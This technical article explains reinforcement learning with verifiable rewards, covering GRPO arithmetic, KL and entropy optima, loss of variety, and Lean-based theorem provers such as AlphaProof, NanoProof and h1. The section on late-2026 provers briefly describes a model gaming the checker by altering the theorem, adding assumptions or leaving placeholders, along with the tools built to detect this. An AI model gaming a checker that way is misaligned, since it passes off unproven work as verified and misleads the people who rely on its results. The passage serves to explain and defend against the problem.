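# Reinforcement learning for formal and mathematical output, and what happens when the external signal is removed

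## How a checked reward changes what a model writes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose solutions a computer program can check. The model writes many attempted solutions, the program marks each one, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and formal proof, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to a published training recipe, Tülu 3, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. They report that it now underlies most openly released reasoning models.

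The training procedure gets all its information about right and wrong from the mark. How much information does the mark need to contain, and what happens to the model if the mark is wrong, the same for every attempt, or supplied by the model itself? The update rule is the same in all these cases, so the explanation starts there.

### Sampling, checking, updating

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the sampled tokens gives the probability of the whole output. For a given problem, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might write, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The checker, called a "verifier" in many papers, is any procedure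 that scores an output, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running a program against tests, or using a second language model to judge the output.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, from the policy for one problem.
2. Run the checker on each rollout. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
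3. Compare each reward with the average of its group.
4. Change the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) slightly, so that above-average rollouts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The next round samples from the updated policy. No one ever shows the model a correct solution. The checker may contain an answer key, but it returns only a number. If the policy never writes an acceptable output, training has no such output to make more likely.

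The most common version of this loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions and updated the model once after each round of sampling. It scored the outputs with a learned reward model; DeepSeek-R1 later combined GRPO with automatic checks. *DeepSeekMath* also provides evidence that fresh sampling matters. With a simpler method that trains only on correct outputs, sampling from the current model worked about as well as sampling only from the starting model early in training, but clearly better later, once the current model had diverged from the starting one.

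### The policy gradient

Step 4 needs a rule for changing billions of parameters at once. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for the problem, $y$ for an output and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to that output. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The policy gradient is the average of this direction over sampled outputs, with each output weighted by its advantage $A$, meaning how much better it scored than a baseline:

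$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one factor gives the direction of the update and the other, the advantage, scales it. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage changes nothing.

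The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible outputs of each output's probability times its reward. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the reward of any particular output. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over the policy's own outputs, which can be estimated by sampling. Because the derivation never differentiates the reward, the checker can be a compiler, a proof assistant or any other program, and the training procedure needs no access to its workings.

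Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the updates, and that noise is considerable with few samples. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the output being scored, because the log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's own samples.

### The GRPO advantage, worked through

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and takes its baseline from the group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$:

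$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight attempted proofs of one theorem and the checker accepts two. Accepted proofs get a reward of 1 and rejected proofs get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each proof's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each accepted proof, and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each rejected proof. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the two accepted proofs have the same total weight as the six rejected ones, with the opposite sign.

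With $p$ for the fraction accepted, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the two values as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight they come out like this:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
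| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

A lone success in a group is strongly reinforced, and a lone failure is strongly discouraged. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size, which gives the numbers above. Dividing by one less than the group size would change +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

If the checker rejects all eight proofs, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward produces no update. The same happens if the checker accepts all eight. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the general pattern, in which the size of the gradient contains a factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's chance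 of success on the problem. This factor is largest at $p = 1/2$ and zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

Even a flawless checker can provide no training signal. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. With groups of 64, about 53% still contain none. Some training recipes filter out groups whose attempts all receive the same reward, which saves computation but recovers no information from them.

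Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would make the advantages in the worked example +0.75 and −0.25. The argument for omitting it is that division gives extra weight to problems where nearly all the verdicts agree. Lambert treats the choice as a trade-off, because those problems include very hard ones with a single success, where an accepted output may be most valuable.

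The reward also doesn't separate the useful steps in an output from the rest. In the outcome-based form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. A detour in an accepted solution gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem, and a good idea in a rejected solution gets −0.58. Useful steps should appear more often in accepted outputs, and averaging over many rollouts relies on this. But if the checker examines only the final answer, an invalid argument that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward.

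As a further safeguard, most implementations "clip" the objective. They may reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, but once an update has moved a token's probability far enough in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the gradient until the next round of sampling.

### Entropy, the KL penalty and two optima

Making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and after many rounds a policy can end up writing nearly the same thing every time. Entropy measures how far this has gone:

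$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. Four equally likely outputs have an entropy of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one of them has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. An entropy bonus adds $b$ times the entropy to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs.

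A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) ties the policy to a fixed earlier model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty subtracts $b$ times

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The bonus keeps the policy varied, and the penalty keeps it close to a particular model. Their best possible policies differ accordingly. With a KL penalty of weight $b$,

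$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/b)$$

and with an entropy bonus alone,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp(r(y)/b)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total, $Z$, makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the first optimum. For any policy $\pi$, the expected reward minus the penalty equals $b\log Z - b\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the second optimum the same way. Both optima follow one formula because an entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, as *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) explains.

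With pass/fail rewards, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of an acceptable proof by $\exp(1/b)$. If the reference policy writes an acceptable proof 25% of the time, the acceptance rate rises to about 71% at $b = 0.5$ and about 98% at $b = 0.2$. The relative probabilities among accepted proofs don't change, so the optimal policy keeps whatever made the reference policy's text readable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating a prior belief, the reference policy, on the evidence in the reward.

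The entropy optimum has no such prior and starts from a uniform distribution over all token strings up to some length limit, nearly all of which are gibberish. If one string in $10^{100}$ is an acceptable proof, the weight $b$ has to fall to about 0.004 before acceptable proofs make up half of the output. If the reward is the same for every output, the exponential cancels, leaving the reference policy in the first formula and uniformly random text in the second.

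Both formulas describe the best policy among all possible distributions, which a real network may not reach in a finite training run. GRPO also rescales the reward, which changes the exponent from round to round. Mroueh analyzes GRPO with a KL penalty and pass/fail rewards, assuming that the starting success rate is above zero, that there is no clipping, and that each round reaches its optimum. Under these assumptions, the success rate approaches a fixed point that is always higher than the reference policy's success rate. Gupta and Joshi caution that the analysis holds for any pass/fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake.

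Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now switch the KL penalty off entirely. With pass/fail rewards, the training objective then no longer has a single optimum. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the checker accepts the first three. As the penalty weight $b$ shrinks towards zero, the KL optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the reference policy with the failures removed. Without a penalty, any policy that writes only accepted outputs scores just as well, even if it always writes the first one.

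A small penalty does not guarantee the varied solution either. Dymetman shows that if the network can only approximate that solution, then for small enough $b$ the objective ranks a policy that is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on one output above a policy that is 93% valid and almost as varied as the ideal. He offers this as an explanation for why, in several experimental papers, accuracy on a single attempt rises while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts stalls or falls, sometimes below the starting model's. His mathematical argument and small simulation show that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the decline in large models it accounts for.

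### What a proof assistant checks

Of all the checkers in use, a proof assistant leaves the least room for argument. It is a program, such as Lean, that reads a mathematical statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and mechanically confirms that each step follows from the definitions and rules. Here is a complete example in Lean:

```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

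The part before `:=` is the statement that n + 0 equals n for every natural number n. The part after it is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, and it succeeds because Lean's definition of addition turns n + 0 directly into n. If the statement is changed to 0 + n = n, it is still true, but Lean rejects the same proof. The definition works on the second number, so this version needs an argument by induction. Lean's verdict therefore applies to the proof as written. Checking requires no answer key, and a proof that took years to find may take seconds to check, which is why large theorem-proving systems such as AlphaProof train on verdicts of this kind. The verdict does not establish whether the formal statement captures the problem somebody had in mind. Gupta and Joshi count a mismatch between the two among the errors of formal checkers, even when the proof-checking core works perfectly.

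### Signal from outside, reward from within

Lean's verdict is an external signal, meaning information about an output's correctness or usefulness that does not come from the policy. An intrinsic reward is computed only from the policy's own outputs or probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into two families. The first rewards confidence, such as low entropy at each token. The second rewards agreement, for example by giving 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the group's majority.

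The update is computed the same way in both cases. Suppose eight rollouts answer a numerical question and five of them give 12. Under a majority reward, those five get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three get about −1.29. These values are the same even if the right answer is 15, so the update still makes 12 more likely. This effect, called sharpening, moves probability onto outputs that the policy already favoured, whether or not they are correct. It helps only to the extent that those outputs tend to be correct.

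A signal is external if its information comes from outside the policy, regardless of where the software runs. A script that counts votes is a separate program, but its signal is internal because it uses only what the policy wrote. Human text that the policy has to predict is external, even though nobody graded anything. He et al. classify self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions, as external because checking can be easier than solving. That may well make the reward more reliable, but when the model's own judgement alone decides the reward, the information still comes from the policy. Outside information can also enter without passing through the reward, through the choice of training problems or the human writing from which the reference policy learned.

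Training can also go wrong through collapse or drift. Collapse is a lasting loss of accuracy or variety during training. A policy that always writes the same correct proof has lost variety but kept its accuracy. Drift is change that no reward constrains. Suppose the two accepted proofs in the worked example both happen to use short variable names and the six rejected ones do not. The update then makes short names more likely, although they have no effect on whether the checker accepts a proof. Over many problems, such chance effects may cancel out or accumulate, and accuracy can hold steady even as they accumulate.

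"Training without external signal" can mean training with a checker that gives wrong verdicts, a constant or random reward, a reward based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, or problems the model writes for itself. It can also mean repeatedly retraining a model on its own output, or leaving some passages of its text unchecked by any reward.

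## Proof checkers as the source of reward

The external signal in formal theorem proving is about as reliable as such signals can be, so this field shows most clearly what a model can learn from a checker's reward. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. In 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method.

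### AlphaProof, from informal problem to reward

Training on Lean's proof checks requires far more formal problems than people have written. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give the total as about 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 per original problem.

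Many of these translations don't match their originals, but any well-formed statement is still a usable training exercise, because AlphaProof tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and Lean can check either proof. If AlphaProof could only try to prove statements, any statement that a translation error had made false would use up attempts without ever producing a reward.

AlphaProof builds its proofs from tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. The statement 0 + n = n, which needs induction, has this tactic proof:

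```lean
theorem nothing_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The `induction` tactic replaces the goal with two smaller ones. `rfl` closes the first, where n = 0. In the second, where n = k + 1, `ih` is the assumption that the statement holds for k, and adding one to both sides of `ih` finishes the proof.

After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or a list of the goals that remain. A neural network looks at these goals and produces two things: a probability for each possible next tactic, and an estimate of how many steps are left. AlphaProof uses both to search a tree of partial proofs:

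1. Starting from the theorem, follow tactics that look promising or that the search has rarely tried, until reaching a position it has not yet explored.
2. Sample several tactics there and run them in Lean, keeping only those that work.
3. Estimate the remaining difficulty of each new position, and use the estimates to update every position on the path back to the theorem.

Each step carries a small negative reward, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part, but only the longest branch counts towards the score. The induction proof contains three tactics but counts as two steps because each branch is two tactics long. Chen and Jiang explain that the search therefore works first on whichever part looks hardest.

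When Lean accepts a proof or disproof found by AlphaProof's search, the network trains on the sequence of positions and tactics, and the improved network guides later searches. Lean has already rejected invalid steps during the search. GRPO, by contrast, compares each complete output with others for the same problem.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on each one individually at test time. A language model generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original, with the reward still coming from Lean.

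At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

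Training AlphaProof took tens of thousands of days on Google's TPU chips, according to Chen and Jiang, and Google DeepMind did not release the code. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a similar system built from openly available resources. It proved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition and undergraduate problems, with up to 16 attempts at each. The best provers score much higher, but NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

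NanoProof's training records also show that Lean accepts valid steps even when they make no progress. In one representative run, an automatic simplifier could remove steps from 59% of the accepted proofs that were longer than one tactic. About 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search had already reached on the same path.

### Rewarding whole proofs and single steps

Many other provers skip the tree search and write a complete proof as text, which Lean then accepts or rejects. Any language model can do this without special machinery. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) train models this way, with the reward based on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 scores 88.1% on MiniF2F within 32 attempts.

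*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) falls between the two approaches because the model is trained to call tools, including Lean, while it works. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports a score of nearly 88% on PutnamBench, a collection of past problems from the same contest.

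A single verdict on a long proof discards most of the information Lean produces while checking it, such as the location of the first error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds some of this information to the reward by scoring each tactic in a proof. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's acceptance rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines the kind of step.

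Suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs. The acceptance rate is then 0.25, and every token of a rejected proof has an advantage of −0.58. If the fourth tactic of a rejected proof fails, the first tokens of the three sound tactics before it get an extra −0.30, for a total of −0.88. From the fourth tactic onwards, the extra is −0.35 and the total is −0.93. The method therefore discourages sound tactics in a failed proof almost as strongly as the error. The extra is larger in accepted proofs, where the first token of each tactic gets +0.75.

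Kim and Yun compared this combined reward with ordinary GRPO, using 10,000 training examples and STP-Lean, a prover that another group had already trained. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts. ProofNet is a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prover) | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
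| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole-proof and step rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The finer signal seems to help, but only a little. The best result is a gain of 2.5 percentage points over the starting prover, compared with 1.2 for the whole-proof reward alone. The 1.3-point difference is about three of the 244 MiniF2F test problems, and repeated evaluations varied by about half a point. With a second prover, the advantage over GRPO at 64 attempts was 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

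Step rewards alone did worse than the combination, reaching 56.8% on MiniF2F with 64 attempts. A policy can earn reward for sound steps without ever finishing a proof, so the training goal still has to be a complete proof that the checker accepts.

The time limit on checking also affects what the policy learns, because a correct proof that takes Lean too long to check gets the same reward as a wrong one. Kim and Yun tried limits between 5 and 30 seconds per proof and got the best overall balance at 15. A limit of 5 seconds did worst because it rejected even fairly simple proofs. They suggest that moderate limits help by favouring short, direct proofs.

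### The strongest provers of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models working with Lean had overtaken many specialized provers. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested a simple program that lets a model edit a Lean file, read the errors, search Lean's mathematical library and try again until a separate checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in a single run each and the other two in further attempts. Two other systems, Aleph Prover and Humanfia, had also solved all of PutnamBench's solvable problems.

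With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, as did Humanfia and a system called AxiomProver. It also proved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and settled eight problems that a public collection of formal conjectures listed as open. One attempt that produced an accepted proof went through 1,123 rounds of summarizing its progress and continuing, and another ran for 95 hours.

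A model that can edit the file could also get it to compile by changing the theorem, adding an assumption or leaving a placeholder for a missing step. To rule this out, Moalla and colleagues ran each finished proof through SafeVerify, a program that compares the proof with the original statement and rejects added assumptions and placeholders. Kripner and Straka exported every NanoProof proof as a separate file and verified it again, after the system's interactive connection to Lean accepted some invalid proofs. Neither procedure detects a formal statement that misstates the intended problem. For example, the Poincaré conjecture has been proved, but h1 "disproved" a version of it because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis.

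These results are evidence of what Lean can contribute after training. In h1, Lean's messages change the model's input but not its parameters. Moalla and colleagues describe most of the models they used as black boxes, so nobody outside the companies that built them can say how much of the ability came from training on Lean's pass/fail results.

But the amount of information that reaches the model makes a large difference. AxProverBase, another simple program, has the model rewrite its entire proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem for both programs, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting goals, h1 solved 49.

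### When no attempt succeeds

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every proof fails, and AlphaProof learns nothing from a search that finds no proof. This sparse-reward problem is worst for the hard theorems that developers most want the policy to prove.

Step rewards reduce the problem slightly. In Kim and Yun's formula, if all eight proofs fail, the acceptance rate is zero, and the scores of −0.05 and −0.1 remain as the advantages at the start of each tactic. The policy still receives an update, which penalizes steps at or after the first error most strongly. But every advantage is negative, so the update can only discourage what the policy wrote, without showing what would have worked.

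Breaking a theorem into subgoals can make a proof much easier to find. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and the policy proves each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds about once in 3,125 tries, and a group of eight attempts has only a 0.26% chance of containing a success. If the policy attempts each lemma separately, eight attempts at one lemma have about an 83% chance of containing a success. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* uses this idea to create its first training examples. A large general model sketches the proof as a series of lemmas, a smaller prover proves them, and the final model trains on the combined proof.

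The arithmetic holds only if somebody has found the right five lemmas. The lemmas in a poor plan may be false, as hard to prove as the theorem itself, or true but insufficient to prove it. Lean can check that the lemmas together imply the theorem before anyone has proved them, but it cannot supply a better plan.

Tan tested decomposition, without further training, on proving that programs meet their formal specifications. On a pilot set, a system that split tasks into subgoals and revised its proofs solved 69.2%, compared with 46.2% when the same model tried to repair its proofs directly. On a larger collection, decomposition and revision together solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

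Easier variants help in a different way, because they need not be part of the final proof. AlphaProof trains on variants of a competition problem, which works only if the policy can solve some of them and the methods carry over. *Goedel-Prover-V2* creates synthetic problems of increasing difficulty for the same purpose. In both systems, Lean checks the answers to the new problems. A system can also reward the problem writer for producing useful exercises, which makes the writer a second policy to train.

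A curriculum can also choose among existing problems. NanoProof's scheduler first tries each theorem a set number of times. It then lowers the priority of theorems that the policy has proved several times in a row or has never proved, and of theorems with one-step proofs, which cannot be shortened. This concentrates training on theorems with mixed outcomes, where the GRPO signal would be strongest. AlphaProof similarly prioritises theorems that it has not proved or proves only sometimes, and uses more search on those it has repeatedly failed to prove. A curriculum that never retried these theorems would not reveal when the policy had become able to prove them.

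The policy can also attempt a problem several times, seeing error messages from Lean or another verifier between attempts. Tan trained a model this way on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After he removed tasks whose specifications were too weak, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Each of these remedies starts from something the policy can already do occasionally, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

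Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR did better than their starting models with few attempts, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.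 They concluded that current RLVR methods mostly make the policy more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by invalid reasoning, which would inflate the starting model's score. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Lean proofs avoid this problem because they have no final number to guess. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested GRPO on Lean proofs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* and found the same tendency. The trained model needed fewer attempts for some theorems, but it did worse than the original when both were given many attempts. They traced this to GRPO strengthening proofs that were already likely and neglecting rare correct ones. Adding a reward for rare correct proofs improved the results with many attempts.

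Kim and Yun's results are mixed. On ProofNet, the combined reward raised the score at 32 attempts from 17.2% to 18.6%, but at 64 attempts the starting prover scored just as well, as one would expect if training had only made the prover more efficient. On MiniF2F, the gain grew with the number of attempts, from 1.2 points to 2.5, which suggests that training did more than that. Sixty-four attempts are too few to be sure on either benchmark.

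Longer training has produced the main counterexamples. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the model, so the penalty did not keep the model near its starting point. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weak, and pass@k at large k fell on some mathematics tasks where it was already strong.

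In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model failed at every attempt. Rewarding only complete solutions would have given no signal at first, so they began with partial credit for each test passed and then switched to rewarding complete solutions. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% on some families. The partial credit is itself external information, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a richer signal than pass/fail rewards alone.

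Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" solution. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so training can raise a solution's probability from negligible to useful but can never create a solution from nothing. Pass@k measures very small probabilities poorly. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%, and if its true rate is one in a billion, no feasible number of samples will reveal it. In practice, a method that makes such a rare solution common has taught the model something.

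AlphaProof's training on variants suggests that RL can extend a policy's range. Chen and Jiang report that this training often finds proof strategies that the general model misses even after days of searching. Success on an easier variant changes the policy, which brings a harder one within reach, and repeated changes can lead to proofs that sampling from the original policy would almost never produce. Short training runs on a fixed set of problems offer fewer chances for this, and the evidence for sharpening is strongest in these runs. The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. RLVR mostly sharpens by default, but it can extend a policy's range when training is long and supplies problems or partial credit at the policy's current level.

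### Losing variety under a sound checker

Pass@k can fall even if every verdict is correct. For example, a policy might choose among four candidate proofs of a theorem, writing A with probability 0.7 and B, C and D with probability 0.1 each. Lean correctly accepts A and B and rejects C and D, so the expected reward is 0.8.

Assume that each proof has its own adjustable score, and that the probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and dividing by the total. The policy gradient for a proof's score is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward:

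$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

For A this is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. For C and D it is 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08 each. A and B are equally correct, but A's score rises seven times as fast because the policy generates it more often. The gap widens with every update as long as C or D has any probability left.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable and desirable here. The policy's entropy starts at about 0.94 and would fall to about 0.38 if C and D were removed while A and B kept their original proportion. Any further loss comes from favouring one correct proof over another, even though both earn the same reward.

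Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in large models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Without any countermeasure, entropy fell steeply early in training while accuracy rose. Roughly three quarters of both changes came in the first twelfth of the run. Across several model families, accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple fitted curve:

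$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. On this curve, accuracy reaches its maximum of $b - a$ when entropy falls to zero. The curve describes training without entropy control, and other methods need not follow it.

Their explanation matches the four-proof example. Entropy falls when training reinforces choices that were already likely under the policy, and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. Most of the fall comes from a small share of tokens that have both high probability and high advantage. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on these tokens, which kept entropy higher and also improved accuracy. At least some of the loss of variety had therefore not helped accuracy.

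Low entropy is not always a sign of harm. The prover trained with Kim and Yun's combined reward had lower entropy than those trained with either reward alone, but it solved the most MiniF2F problems at 64 attempts. That score is better evidence against collapse than the stable average proof length Kim and Yun use to rule it out. A prover that had lost its useful alternatives would gain little from extra attempts, but its average proof length could still be stable if it kept writing the same proof.

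Other developers restore variety directly. *Goedel-Prover-V2* averages the parameters of different versions of the model to counteract the loss of diversity late in training. In one NanoProof run, repeated samples reduced the number of distinct tactics at 32% of positions. Without changing the reward, Kripner and Straka limited how often samples at the same position could begin with the same token. This raised the MiniF2F validation score by 2.0 percentage points under a small search budget.

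## Rewarding measured usefulness as well as correctness

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is useful. It applies the same check to a proof that n + 0 = n as to a proof of a famous conjecture. For programs and algorithms, developers can measure some aspects of usefulness. Two programs may both give the right answers while one takes half the time, and running them shows which is faster. Including running time in the reward gives the policy information about usefulness as well as validity.

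### AlphaTensor's multiplication game

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor did this before language models were part of such systems. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used it to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks and much scientific computing depend on. As in AlphaProof, a neural network guides a tree search and then trains on the results.

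The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. The saving grows with matrix size, because the entries can themselves be matrices. Strassen's method, applied repeatedly, multiplies two N × N matrices in roughly $N^{2.81}$ operations instead of $N^3$.

AlphaTensor searches for such methods by playing a single-player game on a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The starting tensor records which products of entries the answer requires. For 2 × 2 matrices, it is a 4 × 4 × 4 grid with eight ones and zeros everywhere else.

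1. On each move, the player writes down three lists of small whole numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The first list selects entries of the first matrix to add or subtract, and the second does the same for the second matrix. The algorithm multiplies the two sums, and $w$ gives the entries of the answer to which it adds the product.
2. The game subtracts the corresponding pattern, $u \otimes v \otimes w$, from the tensor.
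3. The player receives a reward of −1, because each move costs one multiplication.
4. The game ends when every number in the tensor is zero, or when the player reaches a limit on moves. In the second case there is a further penalty, based on an upper bound on the number of moves still needed.

Strassen's method, for example, multiplies $(a_{11}+a_{22})$ by $(b_{11}+b_{22})$ and adds the product to the top-left and bottom-right entries of the answer. As a move, this is $u = v = w = (1,0,0,1)$. The schoolbook method scores −8 in the game, and Strassen's scores −7.

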